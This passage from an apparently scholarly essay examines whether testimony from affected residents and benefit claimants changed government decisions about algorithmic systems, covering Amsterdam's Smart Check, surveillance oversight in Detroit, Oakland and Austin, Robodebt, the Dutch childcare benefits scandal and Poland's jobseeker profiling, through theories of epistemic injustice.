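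The caseworkers' own bias is a problem for both readings. Van der Vliet said the panel had always considered the existing process discriminatory, and the city measured bias in it, though perhaps not the kind she had in mind. Yet the city returned to that process when it stopped Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that going back was also a decision, and that the old process had biases too. Here too, statistics were not enough to bring about prompt change. The alderman's remark about critics suggests another explanation, that officials expected more blame for a biased computer than for biased caseworkers.

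The city planned to look further into its caseworkers. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter prepared for the city council in 2024, proposes a trial that would add randomly chosen checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group's benefits contained errors, regardless of caseworkers' suspicions, and the city could compare these results with which groups its staff chose to investigate.

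Complaints were unlikely to provide the same information. From 2021 to 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how staff had treated people, but it did not sort them further. Since 2020, it had registered only four complaints whose subject line mentioned discrimination. Amsterdam also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

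## Community oversight in Detroit, Oakland and Austin

Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop its fraud model, but the city continued with it. Some American cities have given residents other ways to influence such decisions, mostly about police technology. In Detroit, residents could speak at public hearings before elected councillors voted. In Oakland, a commission of volunteers must review surveillance technology before the city council can approve it. Austin invited residents to a series of meetings to help write rules for AI.

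Much of the evidence on Detroit and Oakland comes from Pandey and Saxena, whose study also covers Allegheny County's meetings about its child welfare tool. They argue that the way governments record public participation makes it less effective.

### Detroit renews its facial recognition contract

In 2017, the Detroit Police Department signed a contract with DataWorks Plus for facial recognition software. According to Pandey and Saxena, it did so without public input or the city council's approval. The police then added the software to Project Green Light, their network of cameras at local businesses. By 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups had opposed the technology at several council hearings. On 29 September that year, the council voted to extend the contract anyway.

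Tawana Petty, a community organiser, told the council that the technology was "racially biased and being banned in predominately white cities". The complaint was partly about the software's accuracy, but Petty was also asking why a majority-Black city should accept surveillance that whiter cities had rejected. More accurate software would not resolve that objection. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that crime victims wanted "any and all tools that are possibly available" to bring about justice.

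The campaign had more success the following year, when the council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance. It requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology, except in emergencies ("exigent circumstances"). Pandey and Saxena report that the police decide what counts as an emergency and that the approval process then moves into closed session. Petty warned that the police could extend an emergency repeatedly, and called this "a predictable slippery slope".

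Some exception of this kind is reasonable, because police looking for a kidnapped child can't wait for a hearing. The weakness is that the police define the emergency themselves. Pandey and Saxena do not say how often they have used the exception, so we know there is a way around the vote but not whether the police take it. (The paper is also inconsistent about the clause, attributing it to Oakland's ordinance in the introduction and to Detroit's in the findings.)

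Detroit's residents therefore lost the vote on the system they had objected to, though they did get a rule that covers later systems. They might have had a better chance in 2017, before the police bought the software and began to rely on it.

### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents had organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. Under a later ordinance, amended in 2021, the Commission reviews each city proposal to acquire surveillance technology and makes a recommendation to the council. The council must consider the recommendation, and can approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights will be protected. Annual reports then cover the technology in use. By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed this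 kind of law.

Pandey and Saxena regard Oakland as a partial success and attribute this to four features. The ordinance established a power to refuse before any particular consultation began, the Commission is independent of the police, the city has the burden of justifying the technology, and annual reports keep its use under review. Pandey and Saxena call the power to refuse "a binding no", but it belongs to the council. If the Commission recommends against a camera system, councillors must consider its reasons but may still conclude that the benefits outweigh the costs.

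Oakland also incorporated guidance from a local group, Oakland Privacy, into its official privacy principles, including the statement that accountability means more than being "a passive receptacle for feedback".

The Commission has had trouble getting information. It consists of nine volunteers and had no full-time staff to collect documents from city departments. In 2021, the advocacy group Secure Justice sued, claiming that the police and the City Attorney's Office had violated the ordinance by withholding documents the Commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena treat the lawsuit as evidence that the police were not complying, but do not report how it ended.

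The documents would matter if, for example, the police wanted more licence plate readers and the Commission asked how often the existing ones had led officers to stop the wrong car. Only the police have that figure. Without it, the Commission can still object on principle, but it can't estimate one of the harms that the council is supposed to weigh. The council may then have to rely mostly on the account of the department that wants the technology.

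Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) describes the city council's 7–1 vote in December 2025 to keep using a network of nearly 300 vehicle-tracking cameras under a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety. In August 2026, the city still had not executed the contract, according to a local reporter who had been checking with the police since March.

The vote shows that a council can approve a large surveillance network by a wide margin even when review is required. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the ordinance lets the council approve a system after considering its drawbacks. Comparing the Commission's recommendation with the council's findings and the contract terms would give a better idea of the Commission's influence. Any new terms presumably won't bind Flock until both sides sign.

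### The case against a single reviewer

Measure, the research and activist group that led Austin's meetings, is critical of human review itself. Its founder, Jameila "Meme" Styles, coined the Theory of Interrogative Reasoning, which she and colleagues set out as three questions about any AI system. Who is close enough to the harm to recognise it early and describe it clearly? Who is believed when they present evidence of it? When do those people get a say, with enough power to shape, pause or redirect the system?

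Under the question about closeness, the experience of living with a system counts as a form of expertise. The question about belief is similar to Fricker's concern with credibility, but an institution can fail on it without being prejudiced. Styles and colleagues say that institutions often dismiss early reports of harm as anecdotal, emotional or premature. The question about timing matters because an accurate warning may come too late, as it arguably did in Detroit. The theory also calls for continuous questioning, because systems and their biases change.

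In the interview *Bringing Communities into the Loop* (Styles and Rangel-Pacheco, 2026), Styles calls relying on a human in the loop "dangerous". Her main argument is that one person, with their own biases, ends up deciding for a whole community and may never have been near the harm. She says such a reviewer may have no understanding of the harm an algorithm does to her as a Black woman.

Styles and colleagues add that a lone reviewer often comes in too late to question the framing of the problem. In their example, a generative AI system describes people in a humanitarian crisis only as passive victims. If the reviewer doesn't notice, researchers may build that description into a project's problem statement before collecting any data.

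A single reviewer can miss wider patterns and usually can't question a system's purpose. That is a better reason to add community oversight than to give up individual review. For example, a claimant with a missing payslip needs an official to open her file this week. A meeting of 200 residents can't do that, and she may not want them to read her file.

Closeness to harm doesn't settle disagreements either. In Detroit, Petty spoke for Black residents whom the police might misidentify, and Tate spoke for victims of crime. Both groups are close to a serious harm, and some people belong to both. Interrogative reasoning gives the council a reason to listen to both groups but no method for weighing what they want.

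Jose Teran, one of the essay's contributors, gives a more practical version for people who build AI systems. Before training a model, they would write down who benefits, who bears more of the risk and how else they might define success. Unusual statistics and residents' reports of harm could then trigger a pause. Teran accepts that questioning is symbolic if it can't change anything.

### What 409 residents contributed

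Austin's meetings, called Communities in the Loop, were part of a commitment the city made through the Open Government Partnership, an international body that encourages governments to commit publicly to reforms. The Partnership's *Explore and establish a process for AI accountability* describes a commitment to create and test a framework for assessing AI tools, with ways for residents and staff to report errors, bias and abuse, and procedures for investigating the reports. An official review of the plan rated the commitment's verifiability as "unclear".

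Styles and colleagues report that about 409 residents took part in five meetings in 2025 and 2026. In the interview, Styles says only two had been held so far, one on 19 November 2025 with about 150 people and one on 2 December with more than 200. If all these figures are right, the other three meetings drew fewer than about 60 people in total.

The organisers and the city described residents' role differently. Styles and colleagues call the participants "cogovernors" whose closeness to harm gave them standing. The City of Austin (2025) advertised a free introduction to AI and "community listening session", open to anyone who registered. Open registration tends to attract people who have a free evening and are already interested in AI, and it doesn't select for closeness to any particular harm. Measure may have invited others through its own contacts.

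The timing also fits poorly with a theory that emphasises early involvement. The city originally planned to finish developing and testing its framework by October 2025, a month before the first public session. Either the work was late or the city heard from residents after much of the drafting was done. The overall commitment runs until December 2026, so the city may still have been able to use their comments.

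According to Styles, residents knew nothing about the AI systems the city was using until they heard about them at the meetings. She says they wanted the city to involve them before it adopted a law or policy, to treat their experience as data, and to make policies that last. These requests are sensible, but general enough for almost any city to agree to. Styles does not mention residents asking Austin to withdraw a specific system.

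Styles and colleagues make the strongest claim about the meetings' influence. They write that the meetings produced public briefs that "directly informed municipal AI policy recommendations", but they do not name a recommendation or say how a brief changed it. They are also close to the project. Measure led the listening sessions, and Styles is a vice president of the Austin AI Alliance, the city's other partner.

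City documents provide little confirmation. Three weeks after the December meeting, Laake (2025), the city's chief information officer, reported to the council in *Staff Response to Artificial Intelligence Resolution 20250424-055*. She described plans for a register of AI systems, new risk assessments and a survey of residents. She mentioned the accountability project but not the meetings or any briefs. This doesn't rule out a later influence, since the series continued into 2026.

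The plans responded to a resolution the council passed in April 2025, seven months before the first meeting. The city was then using AI to help review permits, detect wildfires and direct non-emergency calls, according to *Austin wants to improve its AI policies — and protections* (Moreno-Lozano, 2025). In the resolution, the council told staff to combine every use of AI with human review and called for rules against policing and employment decisions based solely on AI. Austin had therefore already chosen human review, which Styles considers inadequate, though it could still add community oversight.

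State law may limit what the city can add. UT Austin's *Ethics First* notes that a new Texas law restricts how local governments regulate AI. Laake expected compliance with that law to fulfil most of the resolution's requirements, but the two differ on discrimination. Under the resolution, the city was to suspend any tool with a discriminatory bias that broke its guidelines. The state law prohibits intentional discrimination, and unequal effects alone are not enough to prove intent. A resident who shows that a city tool makes more mistakes in her neighbourhood might therefore have a good case under the resolution but none under state law.

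Measure is also testing interrogative reasoning with 13 community organisations across the United States. Each works through a 12-step research process in which an AI system helps draft material such as a problem statement. Members check the draft for stereotypes, cultural mistakes, omissions and invented facts, and the system revises it. There are no results yet, and Styles and colleagues call the method "unproven". Even good results would have limited relevance to public decisions, because these organisations control their own projects and can reject any draft they dislike, while benefit claimants have no such power over their risk scores.

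### Protest and Austin's surveillance ordinance

Austin residents had a clearer effect on policy when they opposed particular cameras. KUT's *Austin ended its license plate reader program* (2026) reports that the city ended its own contract with Flock, a license plate reader company, in June 2025 after a campaign in which dozens of people spoke at City Hall. They feared that the readers would help immigration enforcement and lead to wrongful arrests.

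Another dispute was over security cameras in parks. From 2022 until August 2025, the parks department placed camera trailers at 15 locations with frequent car break-ins. Break-ins fell by more than half while the cameras were there, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council removes agenda item to vote on AI security cameras*. This is fairly good evidence that the trailers helped, especially as one councillor said break-ins at a park in her district went straight back up after they left. But some of the drop might have happened anyway, because the city put the trailers where crime was high, and unusually high crime often falls by itself.

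A proposed contract with another company, Live View Technologies, met strong opposition. Protesters objected to data collection and to cameras that could use AI to issue spoken commands. *Austin surveillance guidelines passed* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the city withdrew the contract from the council's agenda in the summer of 2025 and again in February 2026.

Between the two withdrawals, Austin's Technology Commission, a volunteer advisory body, voted 7–0 to recommend a procedure similar to Oakland's. Its *Recommendation for Establishing Community Input and Technology Commission Review* (2025) cited both the Flock contract and the park trailers. The commission asked the council to give early notice of sensitive technology contracts, refer them to the relevant commission and hold at least one public forum before approving them. It also asked for a list of forbidden uses that would require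 the council to reject a contract immediately.

On 5 February 2026, Austin's city council unanimously passed a resolution called the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act. Everyone who commented on it that day supported it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act* (2026). The council passed the resulting ordinance 10–0 on 23 April, according to Y'ALL, City Hall (2026), a website that follows the council's agenda. The ordinance covers how every city department adopts, buys, uses and reviews surveillance technology. KUT reports that the TRUST Act requires police to disclose their use of such technology even in emergencies. This appears stricter than Detroit's rule.

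In *What To Know About Austin's TRUST Act*, Thompson and Bradshaw both trace the policy to the backlash against the park cameras. Neither credits Communities in the Loop, although the meetings took place during the same months and some residents may have taken part in both. The best-documented changes in Austin so far followed objections to a specific contract that councillors were about to vote on.

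KUT found that after the Flock contract ended, Austin police obtained data from Flock cameras belonging to police in Round Rock and Sunset Valley. Officers had to request the data and couldn't search the systems directly. Council Member Mike Siegel called this a "major gap" in the city's rules. After the station asked about it, the police said they were reviewing their policy.

### The legibility trap

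Pandey and Saxena offer a general explanation of why consultation so often leaves a system unchanged. They draw on the political scientist James Scott's idea that governments make society "legible" by simplifying it into standard categories that officials can administer. They argue that governments do the same to participation, because an agency can account only for what it has recorded. The agency counts attendance, sorts comments by theme and writes compliance reports, and it usually chooses the categories before anyone speaks.

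A request to delete footage after 60 days fits easily into such a record, and officials can act on it, but it is harder to accommodate a demand not to install cameras at all or a complaint that the city always watches the same neighbourhoods. Pandey and Saxena argue that records tend to leave these objections out or turn them into milder ones. The agency can then truthfully say that it consulted people, even though the objections most likely to restrict it have disappeared. They call this the legibility trap and think it can happen even when officials are sincere.

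To test the idea, they analysed 22 documents from Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland, including contracts, policies, ordinances, evaluations and material from community groups. They coded each document for five things:

- voice representation, or whether residents appear in direct quotations, paraphrases or statistics, or not at all;
- input language, such as "feedback", "concerns" or "opposition";
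- decision language, meaning the terms in which officials justify what they did;
- structural position, or where residents' views appear, which can range from a legal precondition to an appendix;
- absence markers, which are claims that residents made elsewhere but that the official document omits.

They counted an omission only if another source showed that somebody had made the claim. This is a useful safeguard, since an objection may be missing because nobody raised it. Both researchers coded all the documents and resolved disagreements through discussion, but they did not report how often they had agreed. Most disagreements were about whether a passage belonged under input language or absence markers. This matters because their argument depends on distinguishing objections that officials reworded from those they left out.

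Pandey and Saxena's comparison of Oakland with Allegheny County also has a weakness. They contrast Oakland's ordinance, which makes consultation a condition of approval, with a question-and-answer document that presents consultation as something the county did. The legal difference is real, but the wording of the two documents would differ anyway, because an ordinance imposes duties and a public information sheet describes activities. Comparing the laws that governed each decision would be fairer.

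The paper's main source for the Detroit vote is a public report by the radio station WDET, not the council's own record. The report quotes Petty's criticism directly. The paper's summary says that officials recorded "opposition to contract renewal" but filtered out the demand not to deploy the technology. These demands are nearly the same, since refusing to renew the contract would presumably have stopped the police from using the software under it.

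Records sometimes include demands not to deploy a system, so the stronger version of the legibility trap, that records leave these demands out, doesn't hold in general. Amsterdam had its panel's advice to stop in writing, and Allegheny County's 2024 paper reported that parents wanted the money spent on families, but neither objection changed the decision. A more plausible version is that officials know how to act on a request for a shorter retention period but often have no procedure for deciding whether a system should exist.

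### Witnessing and the harm of getting no answer

Pandey and Saxena also borrow the philosopher Kelly Oliver's distinction between testimony and witnessing. Testimony here means only the preferences and concerns that a consultation can document. People are witnessing when they speak about unjust conditions that lie outside the consultation's categories. On this view, Petty was witnessing when she described how Detroit watched its Black residents. The council then treated her statement as a preference about police tools and weighed it against what crime victims wanted.

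This differs from the hermeneutical injustice that Carmita Wood suffered, because Petty had the words for her experience and the councillors could presumably understand them. According to Pandey and Saxena, she lacked a response. Following Oliver, they argue that people's sense that they can act depends partly on being able to address others and get an answer. An institution that repeatedly asks people to speak and gives no substantive answer can therefore harm them, separately from any effects of its technology.

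Their evidence from these cases is mainly Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning. Being ignored is plausibly worse than losing an argument, but her remark doesn't show which of the two exhausted her, since a campaigner who received a careful reply and lost every vote might be exhausted too. Interviews with people who lost after receiving a proper answer would help separate the two.

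### Unheard or outvoted?

Councillors can understand a complaint, take it seriously and still decide that something else matters more. In that case there has been uptake, even though the person complaining lost. Pandey and Saxena tend to treat an unchanged decision as a sign that participation failed. By that standard, any group whose demands a council rejects could claim that nobody had listened, including two groups that wanted opposite things.

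A council may drop a contract because the protest is embarrassing or an election is close, without considering whether the protesters are right, so winning doesn't prove that officials listened. Better signs of uptake are a reply to the reason behind an objection, a change in the proposal that responds to that reason, or a councillor who votes differently because of it.

On this test, Detroit's council seems to have heard Petty's conclusion but not answered her reasons. Tate's point about victims was a reason to keep the software, but it did not address whether the software misidentified Black people more often, or why Detroit should accept what whiter cities had banned. He could have replied that detectives would check every match, or that Black victims of crime would benefit from the technology. A short news report leaves out most of a debate, so he or a colleague may have given such a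 reply at the meeting. A full recording would show whether they did.

Austin's park cameras are a clearer example of being outvoted. The contract returned to the council later in 2026 with stricter conditions, listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council approves mobile park security camera contract*. The cameras would not use facial recognition or read licence plates. The city would delete footage after 60 days unless an investigation needed it, publish the trailers' locations and carry out audits. The company could not use the city's data, and nobody could use it to train AI models. Some of these terms were already in the proposal the city withdrew in February. One mother told reporters then that she couldn't check how securely the company would keep images of her daughter. The limits on footage and data at least partly address her worry.

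The council narrowly approved the contract, with three members against and one abstaining. Ryan Alter, who voted for it, argued that people should be as safe in a park as in a supermarket car park. Siegel voted against it because the cameras could still profile people and talk to them, functions the city had turned off but was still paying for. Protesters had complained in February about cameras that issued commands. They lost, but before the vote one councillor made a version of their argument and another explained why he disagreed. Petty appears to have received less of a response in Detroit.

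## Why testimony failed to change decisions

In most of the cases so far, people affected by a system could speak to somebody about it, but the cases differ in how early they could speak and how much the listener could do.

| Case | Who could speak, and when | Who heard them | What the listener could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail hearings | Defendants, usually through a lawyer, before the decision | A judge, who might also have the risk score | Reject the recommendation | Judges rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, but the trial did not measure the effect of what defendants said |
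| Allegheny County call screening | The caller, before the decision; parents, usually after it | Call screeners and supervisors | Overrule the score | Staff caught many scores that were too low; the county dismissed parents' later objections to the tool |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, after payments had stopped | Benefits officials, then judges | Approve the claim or uphold an objection | Officials demanded full repayment, and the highest court allowed this until October 2019 |
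| Robodebt | Recipients, after the computer had found a discrepancy | An online form, then reviewers and a tribunal | Cancel one person's debt | The government unlawfully claimed money from about 433,000 people |
| MIDAS in Michigan | Claimants, before the finding if they saw the questionnaire | Often nobody, then a judge on appeal | Reverse one finding | The agency later reversed 85 percent of the computer-only findings in its final review |
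| Amsterdam's Smart Check | A panel of benefit recipients and advocates, before the pilot | City staff | Change or stop the project | The city removed some variables, then stopped 20 months later, after the pilot |
| Detroit facial recognition | Residents, three years after the police signed the contract | Elected councillors | Refuse to renew | The council renewed the contract and later passed a surveillance ordinance |
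| Oakland surveillance | A volunteer commission, before council approval | Elected councillors | Refuse approval | In 2025 the council voted 7–1 to keep nearly 300 vehicle-tracking cameras |
| Austin cameras | Residents, while the city was deciding on contracts | Elected councillors | Refuse a contract | The city ended one contract and approved another with stricter limits |

### Late hearings and missing answers

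Many people got a hearing only after the government had committed to a system, as in Detroit and the Netherlands. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from a research project in eight European countries, reports that caseworkers and affected people rarely take a direct part in designing or introducing these systems. But an early hearing doesn't guarantee influence. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its panel more than a year before the live pilot, then went ahead against the panel's advice.

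People also had to argue their case without knowing the reasons for the decision. Toeslagen often wouldn't tell parents which document was missing, and Australia's DHS didn't warn recipients that it would average the yearly income it asked them to confirm. Families in Allegheny County cannot see their scores. People in this position have to guess which facts matter, and an official may then take an irrelevant reply as a sign that they have no good answer.

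Those who heard a complaint were often free to ignore the wider problem it raised. DHS could lose a case at the tribunal, cancel that person's debt and keep using averaged income to calculate other people's debts. Oakland's councillors, by contrast, must consider their commission's recommendation, though they can still reject it.

In these cases, evidence counted when it came in a form that officials already treated as authoritative, such as a bias test, a legal opinion or an internal file. Statistics played this role in Amsterdam, where the city stopped after the pilot's bias figures came in. Robodebt ended after official legal advice, and a regulator used the tax authority's own files to establish the facts behind the Dutch complaints about nationality. A benefit recipient can rarely produce any of this evidence alone.

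Officials can have a good reason to ask for statistics, because one woman's experience cannot show that a model wrongly flags women more often than men. But she doesn't need statistics to show that she earned nothing in March. Statistics alone also could not have settled the Amsterdam panel's objection that the system was disproportionate.

### Where speaking up made a difference

Testimony did sometimes change decisions. Judges in Michigan changed many of the unemployment agency's decisions on appeal, and screeners in Allegheny County caught many scores that were too low. Both groups had information that the first decision lacked and the authority to act on it.

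These successes corrected individual cases but did not change the system. The clearest changes to a whole system came in Austin, where residents objected to specific contracts before councillors who could refuse to sign them. Unlike benefits managers, councillors also need votes.

### Fricker's fair listener

According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, Fricker's 2007 book proposes two virtues to prevent epistemic injustice. A listener with the virtue that addresses testimonial injustice notices when prejudice may have lowered her trust in a speaker and raises it to compensate.

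The Amsterdam pilot manager's complaint that the panel was too emotional may be an example. A manager with Fricker's virtue would ask himself whether he would say the same of accountants who objected to the same project, and would then consider the panel's argument about proportionality on its merits. This might have improved the discussion, but the manager joined the team after the city first decided to continue, so his attitude can't explain that decision. Even a perfectly fair listener might have understood the panel and still concluded that sparing people investigations mattered more.

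An official who suspects herself of prejudice also can't easily tell how much she has underrated a claimant, which makes it hard to know how much to compensate. If she overcorrects, she will believe some false accounts. Sherman (2016) argues in *There's No (Testimonial) Justice* that pursuing a virtue is the wrong solution to epistemic injustice.

### Anderson's fair institution

Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, accepts that individual virtue is important but argues that social systems must also be just. She focuses on the principles by which institutions gather and assess testimony. The people in a system can each behave fairly and still together give some speakers less credibility than they deserve. For instance, every official in an agency might sensibly put more trust in a clear letter with complete paperwork. People with little schooling or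 no fixed address would then lose repeatedly, even though no official was prejudiced against them.

The Dutch appeals process could repeat a mistake in a similar way. Suppose the first official rejects 80 valid claims, and all 80 parents object and then go to court. If the official handling the objection and the judge each review the evidence independently and correct half of the mistakes that reach them, 20 parents will still lose. If both rely on the first official's file, all 80 will lose after three formal hearings, because only the first official will have weighed their evidence.

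The numbers are invented, but Toeslagen's handling of objections was in fact not independent of the first assessment. The case only partly fits Anderson's account, because the officials who withheld information to get the result they wanted were not acting fairly.

Anderson focuses on the need to bring different institutions and people into the same inquiry. The Dutch government did badly at this. Parents' letters went to the social affairs minister, while Toeslagen answered to the finance ministry.

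In a talk abstract in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker credits Anderson with the shift from a purely "transactional" idea of testimonial injustice, between a speaker and a hearer, to one that includes structural injustice. The two remedies are compatible, and an agency could need both.

### Does it have to involve prejudice?

Hulstijn and colleagues apply these ideas to the Dutch scandal and to Robodebt. They call an unfair decision an epistemic injustice when it can be traced to a difference in what groups of people know. This covers the parent who could not find out which document was missing, whether or not the official was prejudiced. Their notion is much broader than Fricker's, because a government agency nearly always knows things that a claimant does not. Whether a decision counts as an epistemic injustice therefore depends mostly on whether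 it was unfair, and someone still has to explain what made it unfair.

Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, argue that an epistemic injustice happens when someone's standing as a knower, or credibility as a source, is incorrectly reduced because of their marginal or subordinate social position. They argue that anyone subordinate to an institution that uses data science can suffer this injustice, including a university lecturer. On this view, a Robodebt recipient could have suffered it even if officials had no prejudice against people like her, provided that they discounted her word because she was a recipient. Symons and Alvarado object to stretching the term to cover unequal access to information or education, so the Dutch parent's lack of information would not be enough by itself.

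We find the narrower definition more useful for diagnosis, because an agency could tell a parent which document is missing or believe her once she sends it, and do either one without the other.

Symons and Alvarado also accept that not every harm to someone's credibility is unjust. In Michigan, the agency upheld some of its fraud findings in its final review. An agency cannot accept every denial, because dishonest claimants also deny fraud.

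How far an agency should discount a denial depends on how often its system accuses honest people. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants are lying, and a model flags 20 of them along with 180 honest applicants. If all 200 say they are honest, 180 of them, or 90 percent, are telling the truth. If the model flags the same 20 liars but only 10 honest applicants, just a third of the denials are true. An agency that hasn't measured its system's error rate has no basis for treating denials with suspicion. Uptake requires officials only to check what a person says, for example by asking an employer for pay records, and they can do this without believing it beforehand.

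### People who hold back

The discussion so far assumes that people speak. In a 2011 article, the philosopher Kristie Dotson distinguished two ways of silencing them, and The Feminist Wire quotes her definitions. Testimonial quieting happens "when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower". Testimonial smothering happens when speakers limit their testimony to what they think the audience is competent to hear. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) defines smothering a little differently, as holding back because one expects a hostile response.

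The difference between the two definitions of smothering matters for Robodebt. Someone who decided not to complain after seeing the minister use recipients' information in the media was anticipating hostility. Dotson's own definition fits her less well, because she had no reason to think the government would fail to understand her. Better-trained staff might help someone who expects to be misunderstood, but they can't do much for someone who fears seeing her own file in a newspaper.

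Smothering is hard to measure because it leaves little evidence. Some people who never answered Robodebt's letters may have thought it pointless to explain, but others may not have received one or may have had no good explanation. Interviews with people who did not reply would help separate these groups.

An agency shouldn't take a low number of complaints as a sign that nothing is wrong. Amsterdam had hardly any complaints with discrimination in the subject line, yet its own test found bias in caseworkers' decisions. Applicants may have been afraid to complain, or unable to tell how the city was treating anyone else.

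### People who cannot compare experiences

Milano and Prunkl explain this second possibility in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*. They use "epistemic fragmentation" to mean a state in which people have little or no access to information about one another's circumstances. When a computer treats everyone individually, a person can't tell whether her experience is bad luck or part of a pattern.

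Milano and Prunkl divide the growth of shared understanding into three steps: people form a concept, the wider society takes it up, and individuals recognise that it applies to them. All three steps depend on places where people can compare experiences, such as the Cornell seminar where Lin Farley and her students had been discussing unwanted sexual advances. Carmita Wood, whose story Fricker tells, came to understand what had happened to her after she spoke to Farley.

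Fragmentation can block any of the steps. A woman may know what sex discrimination is and still not realise that it explains why she sees only advertisements for badly paid jobs. Milano and Prunkl point to an American healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Scientists discovered the problem through routine statistical checks. The patients could hardly have discovered it themselves, because they did not know that an algorithm was assessing them.

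Milano and Prunkl write mainly about online profiling, but the Dutch case supports extending their argument to welfare quite well. The risk model picked about 100 claims a month from all over the country, and a parent whose claim it selected had no obvious way of finding the other parents. The fraud team, by contrast, could stop payments to every family at a nursery. The businesses that noticed signs of discrimination, in Almere and Eindhoven, dealt with many families and could see a pattern that a single parent could not. The comparison is imperfect because stopping payments to dozens of families in one place is easier to notice anyway.

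Robodebt shows the limits of comparing experiences. Recipients told their stories in the press within months of the first mass notices, but the government kept relying on income averaging for almost three more years.

Fragmentation also limits what people can learn from their own experience, which supports a common objection to relying on those closest to a harm. A Dutch mother with a second nationality who loses her benefit might blame the risk model for discriminating against her. She has been harmed, and her nationality may have played a part, but the model treated her only as Dutch. The cause might have been a separate fraud investigation or the rule about unpaid contributions. She might well demand that nationality be removed from the model, but that would not help her.

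Amsterdam's panel also expected discrimination, but the example it wrote down was of a different kind from what the pilot measured. People who live with a system are usually the best source on what it did to them, but finding the cause may require records that only the agency has. Officials who had those records were often wrong about causes too. A Dutch minister accepted the claim that the law required full repayment, although his own officials had chosen that interpretation.

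### Too much trust in the machine

A speaker's credibility also depends on what the listener compares her with. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), which reviews earlier work on algorithms, notes that testimonial injustice can arise when institutions treat an algorithm as more credible than a person. Milano and Prunkl quote the writer Cathy O'Neil, who says that victims of harmful algorithms are "held to a far higher standard of evidence than the algorithms themselves".

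The hotel worker in the earlier Robodebt example had to find payslips to support her truthful declarations, while the department needed no further evidence to rely on a yearly average that couldn't show when she had earned the money.

Symons and Alvarado think these technologies are liable to cause epistemic harm mainly because they are opaque and leave people without a way to correct mistakes. Robodebt suggests that such harm doesn't require opacity. Anybody with a pocket calculator could have checked the sum if the department had told them about it. The damage came from the lack of an effective way to correct mistakes.

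It is less clear that officials trusted the averaged figures, because government lawyers and some experienced staff had raised doubts about averaging. The department still acted as if the figures were reliable. A rule that turns every unexplained discrepancy into a debt gives the computer's results too much credibility, even if no one in the department believes them.

Officials who form their own view don't always side with the computer. Eiermann and colleagues found that child welfare workers in Colorado were unlikely to change their decisions to match a risk score, though the study found no principled resistance to the tool. Excessive trust in machines is therefore a poor general explanation for ignored testimony, but it may still apply in offices where staff have little time or other information.

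### Savings targets and harsh laws

One simpler explanation than any of these is that an agency that needs money has a reason not to listen. If Toeslagen's officials had accepted parents' explanations and reduced the parents' debts, the division would have moved further from its yearly savings target. The Australian government also wanted large savings from Robodebt.

This explanation is strong for those two schemes but weak elsewhere. Detroit's council was considering a police tool, and Allegheny County's screeners weren't collecting debts. The Michigan appeals are a useful comparison because the judges presumably had no savings target, and they changed many of the agency's decisions. But they also saw evidence that the agency hadn't seen, so the figures can't isolate the effect of their independence.

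Much of the failure in the Netherlands came from a harsh law, which let officials demand full repayment even from parents they believed. A better law would have protected many of these parents even from officials who didn't listen. Australian law already favoured the recipients, but the department ignored both the law and the people who pointed this out, so the law gave little protection until somebody could enforce it.

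### Workload and office conditions in Poland

The third rival explanation is that officials would have listened if they'd had the time. Wagner et al. (2025) ask whether human reviewers get enough time, what information they see and which options they have. The best evidence on this comes from Poland, where employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups.

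Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, describe how it worked. The computer took answers to eight questions from existing records, and a caseworker asked the jobseeker another 16 in an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, with higher scores for people the ministry considered less employable. A formula then recommended a group. People in the second group could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised jobs, while those in the third had no right to the regular programmes.

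Caseworkers could change the computer's recommendation but did so in fewer than 4 percent of cases. They had to give a justification only when they disagreed with it. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly, so the low rate doesn't prove that they trusted it. Some worked around it instead, for instance by adjusting the answers they entered. These caseworkers were exercising judgment but would be counted in the statistics as agreeing with the computer.

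In *How Context Matters* (Journal of European Social Policy, 2025), Sztandar-Sztanderska uses the Polish case to argue that earlier research paid too much attention to the mental habits that make people rely on computers. She identifies four influences on how staff oversee an algorithm: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself. These influences are a better explanation than workload alone. More time would have helped a Polish caseworker, but it would not have removed the extra paperwork for disagreeing or created more training places. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any such help.

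The interview also allowed only certain kinds of testimony. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire required the caseworker to choose one main reason from a list. Another question asked what people were able to do to improve their chances of finding work. The answers included working without a contract, although the labour code required a written one. The ministry's handbook treated every answer as a sign of a good attitude, except that the person was not prepared to do anything. A jobseeker who insisted on her legal rights could therefore look less willing to work.

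Even a complete and honest interview could affect only that person's own classification. The ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 20 percent of people would fall into the first group, 60 percent into the second and 20 percent into the third. It later changed the proportions to 15, 70 and 15 without telling the public, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10 percent of the unemployed. It had done no statistical analysis to show that these proportions matched people's needs.

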